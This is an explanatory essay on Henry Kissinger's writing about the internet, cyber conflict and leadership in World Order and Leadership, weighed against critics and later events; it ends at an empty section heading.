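# Henry Kissinger on Digital Technology in World Order (2014) and Leadership (2022)

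## How did Kissinger come to write about digital technology?

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American diplomat and scholar of international relations who, in his nineties, wrote two books that discuss how computers and the internet affect politics. Born in Germany, he served in the US Army during the Second World War and taught history and government at Harvard for two decades, according to the biography from Hachette Book Group, one of his publishers. He then served as National Security Advisor and Secretary of State under Presidents Nixon and Ford. The last numbered chapter of *World Order* (2014) is about technology, and in it he wrote about the internet at length for the first time. He returned to the subject in the conclusion of *Leadership* (2022). By then he had published an essay and a co-written book on artificial intelligence, so only *World Order* gives his view of digital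 technology from before he took up AI.

Kissinger made his name writing about nuclear weapons. In 1954 John Foster Dulles, then Secretary of State, gave a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, that based American policy on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. Many experts feared that this would make nuclear war more likely. The Council set up a study group on the long-term implications of nuclear weapons, and its work led to Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), a book on nuclear stability, arms control and deterrence (preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable damage in return). Segal opens *Kissinger on Cyberspace*, his review of *World Order*, with this story. About six decades after the nuclear book, Kissinger was again writing about a technology that unsettles foreign policy, but this time without a study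 group and at much shorter length. Segal counts about twenty pages on digital technology in *World Order*.

### Legitimacy and equilibrium

Kissinger applied to the internet a theory of order he had held since the 1950s. His first book, *A World Restored*, dealt with European statesmen's settlement after the Napoleonic Wars. Wyne (2015), in *"World Order," by Henry Kissinger*, quotes the book's central definition, in which legitimacy "should not be confused with justice" and means only an international agreement about workable arrangements and the permissible aims and methods of foreign policy. States may still fight under a legitimate order, but they fight for a better place within it, and no major power is so aggrieved that it wants to overturn the order itself, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles.

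In the introduction to *World Order*, Kissinger writes that any system of order has two components. The first is again legitimacy, a set of commonly accepted rules that limit what each state may do. The second is a balance of power that restrains states when the rules fail and stops any one of them from subjugating the rest. Agreed rules do not end rivalry, and a balance of power does not by itself secure peace, though it can make challenges to the system rarer and less likely to succeed. Wyne points out that *World Order* also requires citizens as well as leaders to accept an order as just, a demand that the young Kissinger had kept out of his definition.

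Technology had a place in this theory well before computers did. In his 1968 essay *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy*, Kissinger wrote that the international system's greatest need was an agreed concept of order, and he gave technology as one reason the old one had broken down. Science had removed the technical limits on power, so a state's survival now seemed to depend on chance breakthroughs. Ideas crossed the world almost instantly, and he thought a radio transmitter could put more pressure on many weak countries than a squadron of B-52 bombers. He also complained that diplomacy had become more concerned with striking a pose than with building order, as he would again in the age of social media. Much of what he says about the internet in 2014 therefore repeats his earlier diagnosis but gives a new cause. This can be read as foresight, or as a reason to doubt how much of the trouble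 the internet caused, since he was already describing it in 1968.

### The two books

*World Order* surveys rival ideas of how the world should be arranged. Kissinger uses "world order" to mean a region's or civilisation's concept of just arrangements and the distribution of power that its people think applies to the entire world. He holds that no truly global order has ever existed. The nearest thing to one is the system that European negotiators devised in Westphalia in 1648, after the Thirty Years' War, in which independent states stay out of each other's domestic affairs and check each other's ambitions. He contrasts it with the Chinese idea of a hierarchy around the emperor, the Islamic idea of a single divinely sanctioned rule, and the American belief that peace will follow from the spread of democratic principles. Eight chapters trace these ideas through Europe, the Middle East, Iran,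 Asia and the United States.

Chapter 9, "Technology, Equilibrium, and Human Consciousness", turns from geography to technology. It has five parts. The first two cover the order that the superpowers built around nuclear weapons and the spread of those weapons to other countries. In the third, on cyber technology, Kissinger argues that states now compete in a domain without shared rules. The fourth and fifth, "The Human Factor" and "Foreign Policy in the Digital Era", are about how constant connection affects the minds of leaders and publics. The book then ends with a short conclusion on how a world order might still come about.

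*Leadership* profiles six leaders Kissinger knew: Konrad Adenauer of West Germany, Charles de Gaulle of France, Margaret Thatcher of Britain, Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Richard Nixon, under whom he served. E-International Relations' *Review* describes the framework that connects them. A manager is enough in quiet times, but a crisis needs either a statesman, who works at the edge of the possible, or a prophet, who tries to remake reality to fit a vision. Kissinger prefers the statesman. In the conclusion, listed in SuperSummary's *Leadership* as "The Evolution of Leadership", he traces the shift from aristocratic to middle-class, meritocratic leaders and asks whether modern societies still educate such people. He also discusses the decline of what he calls deep literacy, the close reading of long texts. The reviewer for E-International Relations thought this discussion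 the most novel part of the book, which is fair in comparison with the six portraits, but it is less new in comparison with chapter 9 of *World Order*.

### A governing idea for each age

Kissinger begins Chapter 9 by claiming that every age has a leitmotif, a set of beliefs that explains the universe and consoles or inspires the individual by making sense of events. It was religion in the medieval period, Reason in the Enlightenment, and nationalism combined with a view of history as a driving force in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Science and technology, he says, are the governing concepts of the present.

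He gives no argument or source for the scheme; the chapter's notes begin several pages later, with nuclear strategy. It is very rough as history, since religion and nationalism still govern a good deal of politics, as his own chapters on the Middle East and Asia describe. The scheme works better as a way to pose a problem. Religion, Reason and nationalism each gave people aims. Technology gives them means, including instant contact with anyone on earth and weapons that can destroy mankind, but it is much less clear that it gives them aims. He therefore asks what purposes inform the technology, and then sets out two possible futures. Fast communication may break down barriers and bring about the old dream of a human community, or mankind may careen through crises that it does not comprehend. He leaves the choice open here, though he leans heavily toward the second in the rest of the chapter.

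### The nuclear baseline

Before discussing the internet, Kissinger says that for most of history, the technology that made war possible also limited it. Armies could reach only so far, and messages travelled slowly. A government that sent instructions to an ambassador had to think through what might happen before a reply arrived. This imposed "a built-in pause for reflection" and taught leaders to distinguish what they could control from what they could not.

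Before nuclear weapons, states generally fought when they expected the gains from victory to outweigh their losses, or when they thought defeat would be worse than fighting. Nuclear weapons ended this reasoning because using them would do more harm than any conceivable gain could justify. In the 1950s and 1960s, strategists at Harvard, Caltech, MIT and the RAND Corporation tried to find a limited use for them, on the battlefield or against military targets only. Kissinger judges that all these efforts failed because once one side had crossed the nuclear threshold, the other could always escalate.

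That left mutual assured destruction. Each side kept an arsenal that could survive a first strike and destroy the other in return, so neither had a reason to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on their missile defences, because a country that could shield itself might be tempted to strike. Both governments thus kept the peace by leaving their own populations exposed to annihilation. The peace depended on each side believing a threat that nobody could sensibly carry out, and neither knew what level of damage the other would find unacceptable. Kissinger had already written in the 1968 essay that a bluff taken seriously is more useful than a serious threat taken for a bluff. He reads Mao's talk in the 1950s of accepting hundreds of millions of deaths in the same way. Western governments thought it was deranged, but he thinks it was probably a sober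 attempt to look impossible to frighten.

Kissinger judges whether nuclear deterrence worked partly as a witness. He writes that, to his knowledge, neither superpower ever came close to using nuclear weapons against the other in a crisis, except over Cuba in 1962. In a note, he adds that the American nuclear alert during the 1973 Middle East war served mainly to ready conventional forces. He was Secretary of State at the time, so he was well informed but not disinterested. He also acknowledges that the superpowers fought through proxies instead, and that guerrilla forces learned to outlast armies whose most expensive weapons were useless against them. He doubts that the mutual fear that restrained Washington and Moscow will restrain new nuclear states, let alone groups without a territory.

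Kissinger's account describes two restraints, time and fear, and time weakened sooner. Leaders had almost no time for reflection well before the internet. In 1968 Kissinger himself noted that crews could fire solid-fuel missiles in less than ten minutes. Fear preserved the nuclear order even though leaders had very little time. When he later complains that digital communication deprives leaders of time to think, he mostly compares it with the diplomatic courier, but a fair comparison would also include the telegraph and the missile.

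### What he knew, and who taught him

Near the start of chapter 9, Kissinger says that he claims no competence in advanced technology but cares about its implications. In the acknowledgments, on page 376 of the US edition, he writes that he had never written on internet matters and was "essentially ignorant of their technical side", though he had reflected a great deal on how the new technology affected policymaking.

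In July 2003 (the date is from Network Computing's *Live and Let Die*, a humour column that mocked the invitation), Kissinger addressed a software company's conference in Las Vegas. Pamatatau, who covered it for the *New Zealand Herald*, reported him as saying that the statesmen he knew had more and more information and were less and less secure, because nothing in their training gave them a sense of where political systems were heading. He told the audience that people who learn from books have to train their memories and form concepts that show how events resemble each other, whereas people who learn from computers do not. He traced his worry about accelerating technology back to his 1973 Nobel Peace Prize speech. Around 2005 he told The New York Sun, in *Kissinger's Views on Nuclear Proliferation, Religious Crusades, Children Who Can't Spell*, that technology made ideas easier to package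 than to produce. He had just looked himself up on Google, found some 500,000 references, and wondered how anyone could get through them.

One sentence in chapter 9 of *World Order* appears almost word for word in Kissinger's undated essay *Dr. Henry A. Kissinger Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. In the essay, he warns that foreign policy may become a subdivision of domestic politics "instead of an adventure in shaping the future". *World Order* has "exercise" in place of "adventure". He also compares the change in how people view the world to the invention of the printing press. It is hard to say which text came first, but the essay and the Las Vegas speech together suggest that his argument about minds and leadership was largely in place before anyone at Google explained the technology to him.

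Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and later its executive chairman, did most of the explaining. In the acknowledgments to *World Order*, Kissinger thanks him for many long conversations on both coasts and for two invitations to visit the company. Jared Cohen, the director of Google Ideas, joined a few of the meetings. Schmidt gives his own account in *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a podcast from SCSP, a think tank that he chairs. He says they met at a Bilderberg conference, a private gathering of politicians and business leaders, where Kissinger asked him how Google worked and why its results were so bad. Schmidt invited him to the company, in 2008 as he recalls, and Kissinger told the staff that Google was a threat to civilisation, which Schmidt says they loved. The introduction to a 2021 conversation, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's *Does Artificial Intelligence Herald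 a New Era in Human History?*, places the remark at the two men's first meeting instead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger said that he did not know Schmidt very well when Schmidt talked him into hearing a lecture on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the many meetings he had thanked him for in 2014. The acknowledgments are probably more reliable because they date from the time.

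Kissinger also argued against Schmidt and Cohen. Their 2013 book, *The New Digital Age*, forecast what new connections would do to foreign affairs, and Kirkus Reviews called it thoughtful and well balanced. Chapter 9 quotes the book on how shared data will make it harder to keep ethnic and religious myths alive, but names Schmidt and Cohen only in the notes. Kissinger rejects the idea, arguing that some societies fight because they understand each other only too well. The notes list the book among "mostly optimistic" works and contrast it with critical ones, including Jaron Lanier's *Who Owns the Future?* and two books by Evgeny Morozov, who attacks the belief that the internet naturally spreads freedom. Kissinger also cites Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows*, on what the internet does to the brain, to support a sentence about the researcher's mindset crowding out the leader's.

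This is the reading list of an intelligent outsider, with many recent trade books and a few technical papers. It may not be entirely his own, since he says that his research associate, Schuyler Schouten, did most of the research and gave it to him in summaries. The chapter contains some small errors. For example, Kissinger writes that Gordon Moore arrived at his law of computing power in the 1960s from his experience as an engineer at Intel, but Moore published it in 1965, three years before he helped to found the company. That error doesn't affect the argument. The gaps in the reading matter more, especially on cyberattacks. Segal complains that Kissinger was not swayed by sceptics such as Thomas Rid and Jon Lindsay, who think the effects of such attacks are limited, and neither name appears in the chapter's notes.

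## Why did he think the internet endangered order between states?

Kissinger argues that states now compete through computer networks without accepted rules or a balance of power to restrain them. In the past, he says, a government could estimate a rival's strength from its manpower, equipment, geography, economy and morale. Wars began with definite events, and even intelligence services kept to tacit limits.

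In Kissinger's account, computer networks upset order between states. Outsiders can't count a country's cyber weapons, which consist largely of code and secret knowledge of weak points in other people's systems. Attackers can hide, and governments can deny any link to them. Attack is easier than defence, so states may put their effort into offence. The line between peace and war blurs, because hostile acts no longer have a clear beginning. He also says one person with enough computing power could disable or even destroy critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, while staying almost completely anonymous.

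His best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Segal, in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, points out that people had long predicted code with physical effects and had produced it in controlled conditions, but Stuxnet did it "in the wild". Kissinger calls it state-backed and says that by some accounts it set Iran back nearly as much as a limited military strike would have. In Estonia in 2007, junk traffic from Russia overwhelmed websites and, as he puts it, "paralyzed communications for days". He also mentions a hacker syndicate that spread enough classified material to affect diplomacy. None of these is a case of what he fears most, because Stuxnet was the work of states, the attack on Estonia did no physical damage, and the syndicate leaked documents.

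Kissinger compares cyberspace to the state of nature, the condition without a common authority that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes said people set up governments to escape. Hobbes thought people in that condition were roughly equal, since even the weakest could kill the strongest, and so nobody was safe. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether one person with a laptop can cripple a superpower. If only a few rich states can do serious damage, cyberspace is closer to the great-power rivalry that Kissinger had studied all his life, and the usual remedies are more likely to work.

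### Why nuclear deterrence does not carry over

Mutual assured destruction depended on each side knowing who had attacked it and on both sides having everything to lose. Kissinger thinks neither condition holds in cyberspace, where the worst danger is an attack that comes without warning and that the victim may not notice until the damage is done. William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 2010 that "a missile comes with a return address" and that a computer virus generally does not.

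*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a game-theoretic paper that opens with Lynn's remark, models several attackers who can each strike one defender. The defender gets an unreliable signal about who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others face less risk of punishment and become more aggressive too. One reckless state therefore weakens deterrence against all the others, a problem that hardly arose between two nuclear superpowers. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, in The National Interest, similarly argues that hitting back hard at every Chinese or Russian attack would tempt other adversaries to attack and risk punishing the wrong one.

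Anonymity protects some attackers more than others. An attacker who wants a concession has to demand it, which reveals what he cares about, and the victim can then threaten that even without proving who sent the code. Thieves and spies make no demands, so their victims can't respond this way.

Kissinger's second difficulty is how to deter attacks even when the victim can identify the attacker. Suppose that an attack undermines the financial system of a major industrial economy. The victim could do the same in return, but the attacker's own financial system may be so small that wrecking it would hardly matter. The victim could instead go after the computers that launched the attack, but the attacker can replace them. Kissinger doubts that either response would deter anyone. That leaves physical force, and he asks how much of it the victim may use, and "by what equations of equivalence". He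 does not say how much bombing, for example, would match a week without working banks. Cold War strategists mostly did not have to answer this question because they could rely on mutual assured destruction.

Part of this difficulty comes from looking for a response in kind. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke (2013) argues that the internet is usually a poor substitute for physical force when a state wants to coerce or conquer. In a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, he adds that cyberattacks have worked best for countries that could deter reprisals by other means. The weak attacker in Kissinger's example can't do this, so the victim can impose sanctions or threaten force. Gartzke's answer makes deterrence more plausible than Kissinger allows, though the victim still has to choose a response that deters without starting a war. The theory of cyber deterrence also wasn't quite as new as Kissinger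 thought when he called it "in its infancy". Soesanto, in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, finds that the bulk of writing on the subject began to appear during the Kosovo conflict of 1998–99 and grew rapidly after the attack on Estonia.

### The disclosure problem and his remedy

Kissinger's remedy, which governments eventually adopted for nuclear weapons, is to combine deterrence with mutual restraint and measures to stop a misread signal from causing a crisis. But he thinks states can't agree on rules of conduct unless they share some understanding of the main capabilities, which are what they most want to hide. Unlike a missile, which still works after the other side has counted it, a cyber weapon may be useless once the victim knows which weakness it exploits and repairs it. Kissinger cites the US request that China stop stealing trade secrets, and asks how much the United States would reveal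 about its own cyber intelligence work. He concludes that relations between cyber powers have "a kind of congenital world disorder".

He still wants the talks. He says agreements may do little to restrain states in a confrontation, but they might prevent a conflict that nobody intended, and drafting them would teach leaders about the dangers. This modest claim is hard to test because a crisis that better-informed leaders avoid leaves little evidence.

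Segal thought that Kissinger was more interested in describing the problem than in solving it, and that much of what he proposed was already under way. The United States had declared a policy of deterrence and briefed China on US offensive capabilities, and work on confidence-building was in progress at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The briefings suggest that the disclosure problem is a matter of degree, since a government can explain roughly what capabilities it has and when it would use them without revealing how to defeat them.

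### The sceptics

Segal's larger objection was that Kissinger may have overstated how new the subject was, and that cyberattacks are mainly an economic threat, not an existential one. Thomas Rid and Jon Lindsay, the two sceptics Segal named, had both published their cases before *World Order* came out.

Rid (2013) means the title of *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* fairly literally. His article of the same name defines an act of war as a potentially lethal act of force used for a political end, and he finds no recorded cyberattack that qualifies on its own. He classes all the politically motivated ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are as old as war. This weakens Kissinger's argument less than it seems to, because Kissinger's complaint was that hostile acts no longer fit the categories of war and peace. Rid agrees in the book that the real challenge is non-violent confrontation,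 which he thinks may rival or even replace violence.

Lindsay's argument challenges Kissinger more directly because it uses Kissinger's main example. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argues that the operation shows that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. He gives some of his reasons in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, an Oxford scholar who takes the danger more seriously. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the expertise that American and Israeli agencies already had. The Iranians had neglected simple precautions and were still using default passwords. Even so, the attackers spent years preparing, and they only reduced the efficiency of the centrifuges, apparently because they feared the Iranians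 would catch them.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, also analyses the costs and benefits of Stuxnet and similarly concludes that any advantage for the attacker depends on the skill of the organisations on each side, and shrinks when the target is physical infrastructure instead of an information network. This makes Kissinger's example of a lone saboteur attacking a power plant less plausible.

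Lindsay also takes the blurring of war and peace as a sign that the normal logic of restraint still works. A state can't easily threaten an enemy with a weapon that only works while it is secret. Because cyber weapons are so poor at coercion, he argues, states use them for constant low-level intrusion well short of war, such as spying and piracy. He also warns against relying on officials and security firms, who have reasons to exaggerate the threat. Kissinger relies on such a source when he quotes the head of US Cyber Command predicting that "the next war will begin in cyberspace".

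Kello is defending his own work, but his reply is also the best defence of Kissinger. He says that the lack of catastrophic cyberattacks doesn't prove that cyberweapons are weak, any more than the lack of nuclear attacks proves that nuclear weapons are, because fear of retaliation may be holding attackers back. This only partly helps Kissinger, since if fear of retaliation restrains attackers, deterrence works in cyberspace after all. Kello makes a better point about accidents. One state may mistake another's spying for the first stage of an attack, and private hackers may push a crisis beyond what governments can control. In 2007, Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective-defence clause against Russia. Lindsay relies on Clausewitz's dictum that states fight for political ends, but this offers little reassurance if the people who start the trouble are not states.

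Weak actors do gain some power from cyber tools. In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, Perkovich and Levite think these tools may be especially attractive as "power balancers" to states and groups that face technically advanced enemies. Rothkopf (2015), in *The Paradox of Power in the Network Age*, expects those with more resources to have more power to dominate, while those on the fringes will mainly have more power to disrupt. Kissinger's argument is much stronger about disruption than about destruction, and he doesn't distinguish the two carefully enough.

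### What has happened since 2014

The first test of his view of agreements came a year after *World Order*. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. The security firm FireEye reported the following year that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond its terms. The agreement restricted the purpose of spying but not its methods, so neither side had to disclose its capabilities. But it had no enforcement, which made it easy to abandon, as Kissinger would have expected.

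Also in 2015, a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. One was that states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The case shows that attackers are less anonymous than Kissinger feared, but five years is a long delay if charges are meant to deter attacks.

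The UN talks on digital technology and international security have since become a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which is open to all states and held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (UNIDIR, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, summarizes the meeting. The delegates adopted an agenda and prepared two working groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect it. They also argued over who should choose the groups' leaders and whether a state may block outside experts from attending. Several said that governments were using proxies so they could deny their attacks, as Kissinger had complained twelve years earlier. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published their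 position on how international law applies. Kissinger's statement that cyberspace had no international standards of conduct is therefore out of date, but the standards are voluntary and states break them. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to the cyber talks for lessons about military AI, which gives a little support to Kissinger's hope that weak agreements would teach something.

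The war in Ukraine gave the sceptics more evidence. About an hour before Russia invaded in February 2022, an attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and cut remote access to thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments publicly blamed Russia within three months. In December 2023 another attack shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, for days. These attacks were serious, but Russia has done far more damage with missiles and drones, and nobody thinks cyberattacks caused the war. This fits Gartzke's view that cyberattacks supplement ordinary force. The effect on the German turbines supports Kissinger's view, since the attack spread into a NATO country that was not fighting.

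Kissinger's claim about lone actors has gained the most support. Criminal gangs have already done harm that people once expected only from states, as in the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, which Ireland raised at the July meeting. France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that discussed AI there, and the meeting's summary records a widespread view that AI automates the search for weaknesses and lets people with fewer resources carry out attacks. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least seventeen organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. Lindsay and Slayton's arguments depend on how much skill and organisation a serious attack needs, and AI is reducing both. Theft and extortion still fall far short of destroying a power grid, but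 individuals are closer to being able to do that than they were in 2014.

Kissinger repeated a forecast, which proved too high, that the ten billion devices then connected to the internet would become fifty billion by 2020. Cisco, which had helped to popularise the figure, counted 18.4 billion in 2018 and in early 2020 expected about 29 billion by 2023. The trend concerned him because each new device is a possible way in for attackers. The number of devices did grow, but much more slowly than he said.

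### Information and intervention

Kissinger also thought the internet could disturb relations between states even without an attack. Here he was criticizing Schmidt and Cohen's *The New Digital Age*. Besides their forecast about ethnic and religious myths, they thought governments would find it harder to argue over historical claims once everybody could see the same source material. Kissinger compared this to Woodrow Wilson's vision of a world united by democracy, open diplomacy and common rules.

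Kissinger argues that some enemies understand each other only too well, and that people can look at the same evidence and disagree about what it means or what matters in it. When their values or strategic aims are incompatible, closer contact may make relations worse. A cartoon in a Danish newspaper and an amateur American film became pretexts for violence in parts of the Muslim world. Videos of atrocities in Syria seemed to harden the two sides more than they restrained them. He grants that fast communication can also expose injustice and may prevent a war that a misunderstanding would otherwise start.

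These examples show that information can inflame a conflict, but not that it usually does. Schmidt and Cohen's argument, however, depended on the stronger claim, and their forecast about myths has not held up well. At the UN meeting in July 2026, disinformation was one of the main threats governments raised.

Kissinger's main political example was the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Western commentators had praised the role of Facebook and Twitter in the uprisings. Kissinger answers that a crowd organised online may bring down a government without deciding what replaces it, and that the police can use the same phones to track the protesters. He objects even more to the Western response. Under what he calls the new diplomacy, a large enough crowd that broadcasts its demands counts as a democratic verdict, and Western leaders must endorse it publicly and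 at once, before anyone knows what the protest's leaders want, whether they can win, or what it would take to help them. He admits that the old diplomacy sometimes failed people who deserved support, but says the new one "risks indiscriminate intervention disconnected from strategy".

"Disconnected from strategy" is the more accurate half of that phrase. In Libya, NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and the country later fell into civil war. In Syria, Obama said the same year that Bashar al-Assad should step aside, but had no workable plan to remove him, and in 2013 he backed away from air strikes. "Indiscriminate" is harder to defend, because Washington did very little when the monarchy in Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, crushed protests in 2011.

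## What did he think screens do to thought and leadership?

Kissinger thought Western leaders endorsed distant uprisings without a strategy partly because life online encourages bad habits of mind. In "The Human Factor", the fourth part of chapter 9, he writes that a statesman must judge where his society stands and where it is heading, and then often lead it somewhere it has never been. The advantages and disadvantages of a new course always look closely balanced, so more facts will not decide the choice. The statesman needs character to choose and courage to go on while few others agree, and Kissinger thinks the internet makes both harder to develop.

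### Information, knowledge and wisdom

Kissinger divides understanding into three levels. Information is facts, knowledge is facts placed in a context of history and experience, and wisdom is judgment about what to do, which he thinks leaders reach only occasionally. Search engines supply information very well. A search can return the size of a country's army, for example, but not whether its government would risk a war. Kissinger worries that people used to instant answers will treat both questions alike and look solutions up instead of thinking them through.

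He also thinks digital technology leads people to make decisions without considering their historical context. He considers a computer a wonderful tool for a single decision separated from its context, but thinks a leader who relies on it may wait for problems to arise instead of anticipating them, and treat each one as an isolated event. For example, a leader who knows how the last three border clashes ended will see a new one differently. He gives no example of a leader who decided badly because of a search engine. His closest example is the Arab Spring, where the pressure on Western governments came from speed and publicity.

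### Personalised truth

Websites tailor their content to visitors' presumed tastes to keep them reading and show them advertising, so two people may get different answers to the same question from a search engine. Kissinger concludes that truth is "losing its universal character". This overstates the effect, because personalisation changes only what each person sees and may come to believe. His evidence is also thin. The two sources he quotes on personalisation are a 2001 paper about price-comparison sites and a 2006 article on whether recommendations would boost online sales.

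Research suggests that he overestimated how much search engines tailor results to their users. Hannak and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, found that personalisation changed about 12 per cent of Google results, mainly because of users' locations and whether they had logged in. Robertson and colleagues (2023) tracked Americans' searches around two elections and found that the news people chose to read was more partisan than the news Google showed them. Kissinger's description fits social media feeds better, because they select material before users ask for it.

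He also fears that small groups at the top of politics and business can now monitor information, shape debate and "to some extent define truth". This fear and the worry that everyone will have a private truth can both come true, though they seem contradictory, if a few companies decide what each of several billion people sees.

### Lonely decisions and data-driven campaigns

Kissinger thought people post intimate details on social media mainly to win approval from "friends" who may number in the thousands. He believed only very strong personalities can withstand the disapproval of so many peers at once. A future leader who grows up this way, with little privacy, may never learn to make a decision that most people oppose. Kissinger cited no research for this, and some politicians clearly thrive on online hostility, including Donald Trump, who built much of his political career on it.

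He thinks elections make the problem worse because they reward the wrong skills. He repeats reports that the 2012 presidential campaigns had files on tens of millions of potentially independent voters, drawn from social networks, public records and medical records. The campaigns could use these files to decide whether to send each voter a letter, a friend or an invitation to a meeting. Kissinger asks whether a candidate still has convictions or only reflects the preferences found in voter data. If winning office and governing require very different qualities, a president may spend much of his first term learning foreign policy.

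In *Hacking the Electorate*, Hersh (2015) found that campaigns knew much less about voters than such reports implied and relied mostly on public records. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had an average persuasive effect of zero. These findings make manipulation less of a worry, but Kissinger's complaint about candidates still holds, because they can waste their time on fund-raising and targeting even if the targeting persuades nobody.

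### Why he thought books were different

Kissinger values books for their inconvenience. Reading is slow, and nobody can read every book on a subject or easily organise what he has read. A reader therefore has to form concepts, as Kissinger had told his Las Vegas audience in 2003, and project patterns into the future. Style makes reading easier and draws the reader into a relationship with the author. A computer stores and sorts everything, so its user can skip forming concepts and projecting patterns. Kissinger makes the same case for conversation, which conveys conviction and personality as well as facts. He thinks people who text are curiously reluctant to talk face to face.

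He also made this argument to Charles Hill, a former diplomat who taught at Yale. Hill ended *Grand Strategies* (2010), his book on literature and statecraft, with Kissinger's remark. Garfinkle quotes it in *The Civilisation of the Book and Deep Literacy*: "Reading books requires you to form concepts, to train your mind to relationships". Kissinger added that a book is too large to hold in the mind all at once, so the reader has to struggle to internalise it. *Misfiring the Canon*, a review of Hill's book in Open Letters Monthly, calls its connections between deep reading and effective statecraft "underdeveloped at best", though Kissinger's remark does suggest how the two might be connected. Hill later helped to edit *World Order*, which began as a dinner conversation between him and Kissinger.

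Kissinger's explanation has a gap. Nobody can read the whole internet either, so having more information should make concepts even more important. He would have to answer that the search engine does the selecting, and that people who never select for themselves don't learn how. That is plausible for someone who reads only the first result, but much less so for a historian who uses the same search engine to find twenty books.

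### What *Leadership* repeats and adds

Eight years later, in *Leadership*, Kissinger called this ability "deep literacy". He took the term from *The Erosion of Deep Literacy*, a 2020 essay in *National Affairs* by the American political scientist Adam Garfinkle. The term means engaging with a long piece of writing closely enough to anticipate where the author is going and what he means. Garfinkle's own claims were broader. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Are We Losing Our Abilities To Read Deeply?* (2020) reprints, he argued that people who do not read deeply typically have a weaker grasp of abstract reasoning, because they lack what the reading researcher Maryanne Wolf calls "cognitive patience".

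American Thinker's *Henry Kissinger on leadership* quotes Kissinger as saying that all six leaders in *Leadership* were "intense readers". He thinks reading gave them some mental distance from the people and events around them, connected them to earlier generations, and showed them a reality orderly enough to plan for. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, he says that reading a complex book carefully has now become a counter-cultural act.

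Kissinger reused some of this material from *World Order*, where he wrote that facts are rarely self-explanatory and that their meaning, "at least in the foreign policy world", depends on context and relevance. *Leadership* repeats the sentence almost word for word but drops the phrase about foreign policy, so the claim now applies to facts in general. The next sentence in *World Order* said that information becomes knowledge when placed in the context of history and experience, but in *Leadership* it becomes "something approaching wisdom". This change nearly removes the distinction between knowledge and wisdom, on which much of the earlier argument depended.

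In *World Order* (2014), Kissinger's main complaint about the internet is that it answers factual questions too easily. *Leadership* (2022) adds a criticism of images, describing a longer shift from print to visual culture that began with television and continued with social media. In a long passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Leadership Quotes*, he says this culture has four biases: "immediacy, intensity, polarity, and conformity". He argues that immediate access to facts weakens the incentive to remember them, that images arouse stronger emotions than words do, and that the internet divides people into hostile tribes, which then police what their members think.

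The last two biases address a weakness in World Order, where Kissinger said both that social media push people toward consensus and that the internet gives the extremes a larger audience. Both can be true, because people can conform within their groups while the groups move apart. The emphasis on images creates a new problem, because much of the internet is text. People read long essays on their phones, which is not visual culture, and they also read text without reading deeply, as when they look up a date in an online encyclopedia.

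In *Leadership*, Kissinger also blames schools and elites. He thinks the meritocracy that replaced aristocratic rule is faltering because it trains "activists and technicians" and neglects character. Law & Liberty's *Middle-Class Statecraft* quotes his complaint that graduates want to be "globe-trotting corporate executives or professional activists" and that few imagine themselves in politics or the civil service. His remedy is a humanistic education that begins in school and continues for life. Its subjects, which Kellerman quotes in *Leadership Lessons*, range from philosophy and economic thought to human geography and perhaps the classics. In 2014 he had also called for better education, but said the inventors of the new devices could contribute as much or more by deepening their conceptual foundation.

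Mathews (2023), in *Profiles in Power*, thinks Kissinger's criticism of education is overdrawn. She points out that schools of public policy have multiplied in recent decades, although Kissinger says few universities teach statecraft. Charities, aid groups and environmental organisations have also grown enormously since the 1960s, and most of their staff feel the sense of obligation that he says elites no longer speak of. Her examples weaken his charge of selfishness, but they do less to answer his point about political office, because talented graduates who join aid groups are not running for parliament.

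### The memory experiments

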